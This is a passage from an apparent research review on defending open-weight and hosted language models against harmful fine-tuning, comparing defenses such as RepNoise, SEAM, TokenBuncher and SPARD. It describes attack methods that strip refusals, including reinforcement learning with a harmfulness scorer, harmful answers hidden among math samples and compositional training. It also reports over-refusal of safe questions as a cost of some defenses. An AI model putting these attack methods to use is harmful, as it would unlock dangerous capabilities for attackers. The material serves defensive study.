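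This is strong evidence that a model without certain knowledge is slow to acquire it, but it doesn't show that the protection transfers. The attack used the same documents from which the keyword list came, so the filter was well matched to it. Filtering also seems not to have affected other fields, since accuracy did not fall on 53 general-knowledge topics outside biology or on common-sense reasoning. That is good for users, but it also means that a filter for biology probably does little to slow harmful learning in chemistry or hacking. This evidence is indirect, because O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew in other fields and did not attack them there.

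O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. Earlier studies had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to make it harder for a model to acquire knowledge in chosen fields, but needs another defense against fine-tuning that unlocks what the model can already do.

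An attacker who wants to teach a model new knowledge needs far better data than one who wants to remove refusals. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, while the 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors. For new capabilities, expert material may therefore limit attackers more than computing power does. It is unclear how much material an attack would need.

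Scoring is harder here too. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested each answer without showing the alternatives. Guesswork of this kind could explain some of TAR's milder failures, such as two attacks that ended at 43% and 44%, but scores above 60% are much harder to explain that way.

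### Harms assembled from parts

Filtering removes hazardous information but leaves a model's general reading ability, so the model can still use such information when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models the abstract of a relevant paper with each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with abstracts.

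A harm is compositional if it requires several skills, none of which amounts to the harm alone. As a harmless example, suppose a defender wants to keep a model from learning a toy cipher that reverses a word and then moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "tac" and then "ubd". The defender builds the defense from examples of complete encodings. The attacker trains the model separately on reversing words and on shifting letters, then asks it to do both in order.

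A defense could fail here while working as designed. Both exercises are harmless, and any defense that meets the trainability condition has to let the model learn them. If the model performs each of the two steps correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it encodes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of words correctly without having seen any encodings. Screening the uploaded data wouldn't help a hosted service either, but testing the finished model on the cipher would.

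The defender is better off if the construction data cover both exercises separately and the attacker trains on complete encodings. Blocking one step is enough as long as the model has to do both. If the defense holds shifting to 30% accuracy, the model can't correctly encode more than 30% of words. But the attacker's examples might also teach the model to go straight from "cat" to "ubd", and then blocking the separate steps wouldn't help.

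An attacker might also mix complete harms in one dataset, such as 90 examples of fraud, which the defense covers, and 10 of malware, which it doesn't. Ten examples can be enough to weaken refusals generally, so the malware examples might succeed by themselves. With SEAM or CTRAP, the fraud examples might instead ruin the model before the malware examples had much effect. An attacker who knows what a defense covers can leave out the covered examples, so mixtures mainly test a defense against attackers who don't know its coverage.

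The main attacks on RepNoise, SEAM, CTRAP and TAR train the model on complete harms and don't separate these arrangements, so there is no direct evidence of how these defenses handle compositional harm. The experiment with abstracts is only indirect evidence, because the attacker supplied the missing part in the prompt rather than through fine-tuning. A researcher could test the idea safely with the toy cipher by building each defense from complete encodings and then training the model on the two exercises.

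### Harmful answers hidden in harmless samples

Harmful material can also be complete but hard to spot. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) built each training sample from several math problems and their solutions, with one harmful question inserted among the problems and its harmful answer among the solutions. Two models that providers can use to screen data blocked substantially fewer of these samples than of the same harmful questions and answers on their own.

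This looks like composition, but the entire harmful answer is still in the text, so a method that treats each token separately can find it. An and colleagues' defense does this during fine-tuning, which limits it to providers who run the training. It compares the probability that two fixed models give each token: an aligned model (πₚ) and a copy fine-tuned on toxic data (πₙ). With the small setting of β that the method calls for, their formula reduces to multiplying the ordinary gradient on each token by about

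w = min(1, 2πₚ/(πₚ + πₙ))

Both models might give a token in a math solution a probability of 0.6, so w = 1 and the model learns from it normally. The aligned model might give the opening token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, while the toxic copy gives it 0.50, so w = 0.04 and the model learns almost nothing from it. An and colleagues report that this method preserved refusals against both hidden and separate harmful samples, while existing defenses remained vulnerable to the hidden ones. One earlier method mainly protects the first few tokens of each answer, so it helps little when the harmful part starts halfway through.

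That is direct evidence about a change in format, but it doesn't carry over to composition. In the cipher exercises no token is harmful. The aligned model and the toxic copy would assign about the same probability to a correctly shifted letter, so w would stay near 1 and the model would learn both exercises at full speed. The same applies to a harmful fact that neither model has learned. An and colleagues measured the strongest suppression on the early tokens of harmful answers. This works well against unlocking, but it would leave later technical details much easier to learn.

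### Reinforcement learning

An attacker using supervised fine-tuning has to supply harmful answers, but one using reinforcement learning needs only harmful questions and a program that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked three models with this method, using 4,000 BeaverTails questions and a classifier of harmful text as the scorer. The attack usually got past refusals in fewer than 100 steps.

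The attack was more effective than supervised training on the same questions and did less damage to the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it made 79% of answers to StrongREJECT prompts harmful and left accuracy on school math problems at 89%. The strongest supervised attack made 68% of answers harmful and left math accuracy at 49%.

Defenses built for supervised fine-tuning gave little protection. The table shows results for the same Qwen model, averaged over four reinforcement learning algorithms. S uses the undefended model's starting rate of 5.75%. The fourth column gives accuracy on WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues rewrote as openly malicious requests. The original model scored 15% on these questions.

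| Defense | Harmful answers after attack | S | Malicious WMDP questions after attack | School math before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 0 | 64.5% | 89.4% |
| RepNoise | 74.8% | 0.01 | 62.6% | 77.0% |
| CTRAP | 67.7% | 0.11 | 50.0% | 60.2% |
| SEAM | 67.7% | 0.11 | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| Booster | 55.9% | 0.28 | 38.5% | 69.0% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.6% | 1.07 | 7.0% | 87.6% |

RepNoise, CTRAP, SEAM and Booster lost their effect within 50 steps. This is direct evidence that protection can fail when the attacker changes the training method, even if the questions come from the defender's own source. One likely reason is that the model trains on answers in its own words, while the defender fitted the defense to the answers in BeaverTails. Poor tuning could be another reason, since Feng and colleagues used each method's default settings, and SEAM's math score of 36.4% before any attack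 suggests that those settings didn't suit this model. Running a supervised attack on the same defended copies would show how much of the failure is due to reinforcement learning.

The jump from 15% to 65% on malicious WMDP questions probably also comes from unlocking. A classifier that rates how harmful an answer looks can't supply missing facts, so the model must have already known most of the correct answers. A scorer that checks whether an attempt worked, such as by running a program, could let a model develop a new skill through practice. A defense that withstands fine-tuning with the classifier might not withstand fine-tuning with this kind of scorer.

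#### TokenBuncher

TokenBuncher, the defense that Feng and colleagues propose, makes the model's answers to harmful questions nearly always the same. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question and training uses their relative scores:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R)/(standard deviation of R)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt. Three refuse and score −1, and one complies and scores +1. The compliant answer gets A = 1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58, so training strongly favors compliance. If all four answers are the same refusal, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

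The defender therefore also uses reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for low entropy, which means being almost certain of each next token, on 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails. A separate reward on 800 harmless prompts keeps the model close to its original behavior. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient is at most C√H, where H is the average entropy and C is a constant, so entropy must fall a hundredfold to make this limit ten times smaller.

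A second component, the Token Noiser, randomizes the probabilities of the unlikely tokens. Low entropy alone leaves their relative order intact, so harmful answers can return quickly once a refusal is no longer the most likely response. The Noiser trains the model toward a target that gives the preferred token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 at random over all the others. If an attacker then shifts probability away from the refusal, much of it should go to random tokens and produce gibberish.

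Low entropy on the defender's questions doesn't automatically extend to unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues first tested a simpler version of their defense that minimized entropy directly on the defender's questions. After the attack, 42.5% of the Qwen model's answers to StrongREJECT prompts were harmful, compared with 78.6% without a defense. Some of the attacker's questions still drew high-scoring answers, although the attacker's and defender's questions both came from BeaverTails. They credit reinforcement learning with closing this gap, because the model explores more of its possible answers, but the final method also adds the Noiser.

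They then changed the attack data, using SORRY-Bench questions in three forms. The table shows the share of the defended Qwen model's answers that were harmful.

| Attack questions | HarmBench prompts | StrongREJECT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 1.75% | 0.00% |
| Misspellings, slang and dialect | 0.50% | 1.60% |
| Role-play and invented scenarios | 13.50% | 14.06% |
| Role-play, after the defender added 10% of these questions | 0.50% | 0.00% |

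TokenBuncher transferred well to a new source and to unusual spelling, and less well to role-play. If the role-play attack had been as strong on an undefended model as the BeaverTails attack, the suppression share on StrongREJECT would be 1 − (14.06 − 5.75)/(78.59 − 5.75) = 0.89, and it would be lower if the role-play attack was weaker. The score may also understate the damage, since HarmBench and StrongREJECT mostly contain plainly worded requests, while an attacker who trained on role-play would use role-play afterwards. All three forms of attack vary the source and wording of the questions but don't isolate a kind of harm the defense wasn't built from, so they give only indirect evidence of transfer to new kinds of harm.

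TokenBuncher withstood higher temperatures, larger groups of answers, 500 training steps and a reward for high entropy. Starting with supervised training is a more serious challenge, because TokenBuncher was built only against reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues ran up to 2,000 supervised steps on harmful data before the usual reinforcement learning attack. The model became more harmful but lost general ability. Adding SEAM's training objective to TokenBuncher made this loss much steeper, even after very little supervised training. An attacker could still get answers with a harmful tone from a model with the combined defense, but that model was much less capable.

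## How broad the construction data must be

Adding data of the kind a defense missed can repair it. Some role-play questions repaired TokenBuncher, and 230 HEx-PHI questions apparently repaired RepNoise. A defender who wants to close such gaps before release has to divide a limited number of examples between breadth (more kinds and sources of harm in the construction data) and depth (more examples of each). There is some evidence on depth but very little on breadth.

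### Breadth and depth

Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise from BeaverTails samples of several sizes and attacked each version in six ways. The table shows harmfulness scores after the attacks, with the main experiment in the last column.

| Attack | No defense | 1,000 samples | 2,500 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 samples | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
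| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 samples | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 samples | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 samples | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 samples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 samples | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With 1,000 samples, the suppression share is 0.45 against the weakest attack and zero against the strongest. With 2,500, RepNoise did about as well as with 10,000, except against the strongest attack. The results for 5,000 samples are odd. The 0.4 could be a misprint for 0.04, since it is the only figure with one decimal place, and the zeros could come from broken text. The failure at 2,500 could be due to chance, because with a different random seed the 10,000-sample version ended at 0.75 after the strongest attack.

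The number of training steps and the breadth of the data also changed with the number of examples. RepNoise makes one pass over its data, so a smaller sample means fewer training steps. A defender can't assume that repeating the data would make up for this, because at full size a second pass over the 10,000 samples raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.78. As for breadth, Ji and colleagues class as minor the categories that each make up less than 6% of the unsafe BeaverTails data, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than 60 examples of each on average. A larger sample adds examples of the common categories and may also cover the rare ones meaningfully for the first time.

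Other defenses use from 100 examples (security vectors and the null-space gate) to 4,000 (SEAM) or about 5,000 (CTRAP and BECON). *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a defense for hosted fine-tuning that uses only eight high-risk questions, drawn at random from a pool of 24. On Qwen2.5-7B, it kept harmfulness scores between 5.4 and 6.5 out of 100 when 5 to 30% of the training data was harmful, compared with 66.5 to 70.5 without a defense. It is hard to judge coverage from these sizes because the methods use their examples so differently.

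Isolating the effect of breadth requires holding the number of examples fixed. The closest experiment concerns accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added safe answers to harmful requests, chosen either at random or in equal numbers from each category of harm. With no added examples, the average harm rating was 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. With 150, it was 1.48 for the random choice and 1.32 for the balanced one, and the error margins of these two ratings just overlap. With 1,000, the ratings were 0.57 and 0.53.

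In this range, adding examples helped much more than balancing them. But a random sample of 150 from a varied pool already covers most of the common categories, so both samples that Pham and colleagues compared were broad. Their result doesn't show what happens when a category is missing altogether.

Ordinary safety training may work even for kinds of harm that make up little of the training data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the prompts in three evaluation sets. The training method cut the rate of harmful answers in these categories from 29.7% to 7.5%, a 75% reduction, and in the better-covered ones from 16.5% to 4.4%, a 73% reduction. For malware, which made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Nobody attacked these models by fine-tuning, though,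 and a defense against such attacks may need more examples.

More variety doesn't always help with unseen problems either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. It compares one trained on many kinds of failure with the combined output of several narrower ones. The more varied training data reliably improved detection of scheming, but for some other kinds of failure it made little difference or even made detection worse. Detecting a failure is a different task from preventing a model from learning it, so this result is only a reason for caution.

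### Average and worst case

Suppose a defender tests a model by attacking it with each of 14 categories of harmful data in turn. Thirteen attacks end at a harmfulness of 0.10 and one at 0.74. The mean is (13 × 0.10 + 0.74)/14 = 0.15, which looks like a success. But an attacker who finds the weak category can reach 0.74, and if that attack also weakens refusals on other subjects, the model becomes harmful on those too.

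*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports overall rates that differ greatly from the rates for some kinds of harm. After fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data, a guard model let through 17.1% of attacks overall, up from 9.2%. For malware and hacking, the rate rose by 30 percentage points. A repair method then brought the overall rate down to 3.6%, but left it unchanged in four of the 22 categories, including economic harm and privacy, which both stayed at 10%. Some of these differences could be noise, since each category seems to have few prompts. The 6.2% rate reported for harassment, for example, could be one failure among 16 prompts.

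An average can also depend on which harms people ask about most. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the proportion of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. In its example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After weighting, hateful or toxic requests contribute about six times as much as self-harm requests, because they are more common and the model refuses them less often.

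This weighting makes sense for a hosted service whose customers upload harmful data by accident. It doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can seek out a rare category where the defense fails. For open-weight models, the defender should report the worst category as well as the average, with enough evaluation prompts in each category to distinguish a real gap from chance variation. *HarmProfile* (2026) found that leading models differ in the kinds of harmful content they most readily produce, which is another reason to report categories separately.

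### What a clean record proves

A defense that passes every test on withheld categories may still fail on many others. Suppose a fraction f of all kinds of harm would defeat it. If a researcher picks n kinds at random, the chance that none of them defeats it is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Withheld kinds tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
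|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |

RepNoise withstood attacks with five kinds of harm left out of its construction data. Even if these had been a random sample of all kinds of harm, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The result also depends on how failure is defined. RepNoise passes on all five if the suppression share must be at least 0.5, but if the attacked model must be no more harmful than the original, it fails on four of the five at the highest learning rate.

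Wang and colleagues tested SEAM by attacking with all seven withheld categories together, so n is 1. One failed attack gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of kinds that would succeed separately, which is almost no information. At the lowest learning rate, however, the attack met their own criterion for success.

The bound is too low if tests miss failures. With a weak attack or an unlucky seed, a test might detect only 70% of the kinds of harm that would defeat the defense. The bound for 14 clean results then rises from 19% to about 28% (0.19/0.7). The bound is also too low if the categories resemble one another. Violence and financial crime lay close together in the Olmo 3 study, so testing both may add little to testing one. If 14 categories give only as much information as seven independent ones, the bound is 35%.

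The most important assumption is that future harms will be drawn the same way as the tested ones. Researchers pick categories for which data exist, often from a single dataset, and an attacker has no reason to do the same. With open weights, the attacker can also try several kinds of harm privately and keep the one that works. If the defense fails on 5% of kinds of harm, an attacker who tries one kind at random has a 5% chance of success, but an attacker who tries 14 has a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who understands the defense can probably do better than pick at random.

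So even 59 clean results would be fairly weak evidence that a defense would stop a determined attacker. They would be more useful to a provider concerned about careless customers, if the tested harms resemble what those customers upload. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of 210 safety benchmarks test only known, predefined risks and only 34% document which risks they leave out. A claim about transfer should come with a list of the risks that were not tested.

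### Choosing what to cover

Sampling kinds of harm requires a list of them, and the existing lists differ a good deal. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the list in *AIR-Bench 2024* from government rules and company policies.

| Taxonomy | Categories | Origin of the categories | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14 | Earlier research on harmful model output | 16,851 different ones in the larger release |
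| HEx-PHI | 11 | Usage policies of OpenAI and Meta | 330, or 30 per category |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 45, divided into 314 narrower ones | 8 government frameworks and 16 company policies | 5,694, or about 18 per narrow category |

Datasets group harms differently, so matching category names is not enough to compare what was withheld. BeaverTails separates self-harm from drugs and weapons, while Qi and colleagues put all three under physical harm in HEx-PHI. Withholding physical harm therefore excludes more than withholding either of those BeaverTails categories. Some categories also appear in only one of the two datasets, such as malware in HEx-PHI and animal abuse in BeaverTails.

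Zeng and colleagues matched three benchmarks to their 45 categories. HEx-PHI covers 23, HarmBench covers 12, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier collections, covers 32. All three omit categories such as automated decisions about people, non-consensual nudity and discouraging people from taking part in elections. The comparison didn't include BeaverTails, but SALAD-Bench contains Anthropic's red-teaming questions, the source of many BeaverTails questions.

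A harm category missing from the construction data isn't a gap in the defense if the original model already complies with requests in that category, because an attacker doesn't need fine-tuning to get those answers. When Zeng and colleagues asked models to decide whether a person should get a loan, most decided without any warning about using the answer in practice. Rosati and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to test RepNoise on malicious code, because the original models already wrote it on request. A defender should first check which categories the original model refuses. In the other categories, the model needs better safety training before a defense can protect that training.

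A construction set can also cover a broad category of harm but miss parts of it. Most of the 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested refused to write hate speech about age, but many complied when the target was an occupation or a person's genetic information. A set that counts as covering hate speech might contain almost nothing about occupation or genetic information. Checking the finer categories takes little extra work because a language model can label the examples, as in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*.

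#### Sources and formats

RepNoise's failure against HEx-PHI suggests that a defender should vary the source and format of the examples as well as their topic. AIR-Bench has a simple method for varying the wording. For each narrow category, the researchers wrote five to ten basic questions, then made a version of each in an uncommon dialect and another that appeals to authority. This method produces only questions, so a defender would still need harmful answers from several models, in different lengths and styles.

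*STAR-1* (2025) builds a small dataset from many sources. It gathers harmful questions from existing datasets of 100 to 14,800 questions, sorts them into eight categories and ends up with about 1,000 examples for the safety training of reasoning models. A defender could similarly collect examples for every combination of eight topics, three sources and three formats. There are 72 combinations, so 4,000 examples would allow about 55 for each.

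Another option is to reserve whole datasets for testing. An and colleagues trained their toxic reference model only on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 19 categories of harm, and ran their attacks with BeaverTails and data from earlier work by Qi and colleagues. This is a better test than splitting one dataset, although PKU-SafeRLHF comes from a sibling project of BeaverTails and may share some of its style.

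#### Choosing examples for a known customer

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can choose examples for its defense after seeing the customer's data. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with safe examples rather than harmful ones. After each training step on the customer's data, the method checks the loss on the safe examples and moves the weights back if that loss has risen above a limit. In a test where the attack mixed BeaverTails samples into math problems, the attack success rate was 68.8% when the safe examples had little in common with the training data, 11.4% when they were fairly similar, and 16.6% when they were extremely similar.

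Chen and colleagues explain the rise by redundancy, since very similar examples cover only a narrow range of risks. Their solution favors sets that are both relevant and varied. For two examples, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to

(q₁q₂)^(2β) · (1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ measure how relevant each is to the training data, s is their similarity to each other, and β sets the importance of relevance. With β = 1, two refusals about fraud with a relevance of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.9 get a weight of 0.12. If a refusal about malware with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 replaces one of them, the weight rises to 0.38. The mixed pair is therefore about three times as likely.

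The drop from 68.8% to 11.4% may overstate how much relevance helps in general. Some of the safe examples came from BeaverTails, as did the attack data, so the most similar ones may have been refusals of nearly the same questions. A publisher of open weights can't use this approach because the attacker's data don't exist yet or are out of reach.

#### Plotting transfer against breadth

To find out how much breadth a defense needs, the defender can build versions from one, two, four and eight categories of harm, then attack every version with the same categories, all of them left out of the construction data. The defender should keep the total number of examples fixed, which leaves the broader versions with fewer per category. A second series with a fixed number per category would then show whether this had weakened them.

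In the simple geometric model of refusal directions, averaging over n kinds of harm captures n/(n + 1) of what they share, which is 50% for one kind, 67% for two, 80% for four and 89% for eight. Measured protection against uncovered harms might follow a quite different curve. If it levels off early, further categories from the same dataset are probably not worth adding. If it levels off well below the protection for covered harms, the defender should try a new source or format before adding more topics.

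One series takes 36 defended models, with three random choices of categories and three seeds at each of the four sizes. Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise from 10,000 samples in just under two hours on four processors, which cost about 2.80 Canadian dollars to rent. At that price, 36 versions would cost about 100 Canadian dollars. The attacks would add to this, and larger models would cost much more, but computing power is not the main obstacle for a model with seven billion weights.

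When a category fails, the defender can add examples of it, rebuild the defense and repeat all the tests, since a small change in RepNoise's settings can break protection that worked before. But that category is no longer withheld, so passing its test is not evidence of transfer. After several rounds, the defender may have no withheld categories left. It is therefore worth setting aside a few categories, and preferably one complete dataset, and testing against them only once, at the end.

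### What broader coverage costs

#### Collecting the data

Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise was much more fragile when its harmful answers had no safe counterparts. A language model can write the safe answers, but checking them automatically, as was done for BeaverTails, requires a good classifier for the subject. For a new kind of harm, people may have to check both the harmful and the safe answers by hand.

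Harmful answers are the greater problem. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that datasets on subjects such as fraud are hard to find and risky to create, because they could help attackers. If a researcher publishes one with code for a successful attack, anyone can copy both. The risk is greatest for new capabilities, where the examples have to contain the knowledge that the defense is meant to keep out of the model.

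The paper suggests keeping datasets private, imposing strict licenses, using data that are already public, or studying harmless stand-ins for harmful skills. But public data make the defense predictable, and outsiders can't check private data to see whether the "unseen" harms were really unseen. A defender could let an independent tester compare the private construction data with the test data and publish only the degree of overlap. Harmless stand-ins are useful for studying how transfer depends on breadth, but they can't fill a gap in a real defense.

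#### Harmless subjects nearby

Wider coverage brings the defense closer to subjects that customers have good reasons to train on. Examples about poisons are closely related to toxicology, and examples about malware to network security. Existing tests of harmless training mostly use more distant subjects. A model defended with RepNoise did as well as the undefended model on five tasks that turn text into structured data, such as descriptions of video games and restaurants. A model defended with SEAM scored 94.4% on a sentiment task, compared with 94.0% without a defense, and 17.3% on school math, compared with 18.8%.

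These results are good, but they don't show whether a pharmacist could still adapt the model to questions about dangerous drug combinations. A defender who adds a category of harm should also test a harmless training task on a related topic and compare how well the defended model and an undefended one learn it. This could be particularly important for the null-space gate, which already blocks a good share of harmless samples.

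#### Refusing harmless questions

A defense can also make the released model less helpful before anyone fine-tunes it. Rosati and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and unsafe questions for comparison.

| Questions | Model | Refused | Partly refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Original | 7.95% | 3.97% | 88.08% |
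| Safe | RepNoise | 11.28% | 17.29% | 71.43% |
| Unsafe | Original | 86.49% | 5.41% | 8.11% |
| Unsafe | RepNoise | 81.82% | 13.64% | 4.55% |

RepNoise reduced the share of safe questions the model fully answered from 88% to 71%. Most of the drop came from partial refusals, in which the model helps somewhat but also objects. On unsafe questions, partial refusals also rose, while outright refusals fell slightly. The model seems to have become more hesitant in general rather than better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones.

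SEAM had the opposite effect. It reduced wrong refusals of safe XSTest questions from 24% to 16%, and the model still refused every unsafe one. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on harmless questions that sound sensitive, wrong refusals fell to 14% for the undefended model and 8% for SEAM, and correct refusals fell to 90% and 98%, respectively. The two papers' rates aren't directly comparable, since the undefended models started at 8% and 24% on the same benchmark, but SEAM shows that a defense built from many kinds of harm doesn't necessarily make a model refuse more.

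Neither study varied the number of categories, so it is unclear whether breadth increases wrong refusals. Greater depth can increase them, at least in ordinary fine-tuning, where Pham and colleagues found that too many safety examples made the model reject harmless requests. A defender who plots transfer against breadth should therefore also plot the rate of wrong refusals for the same models.
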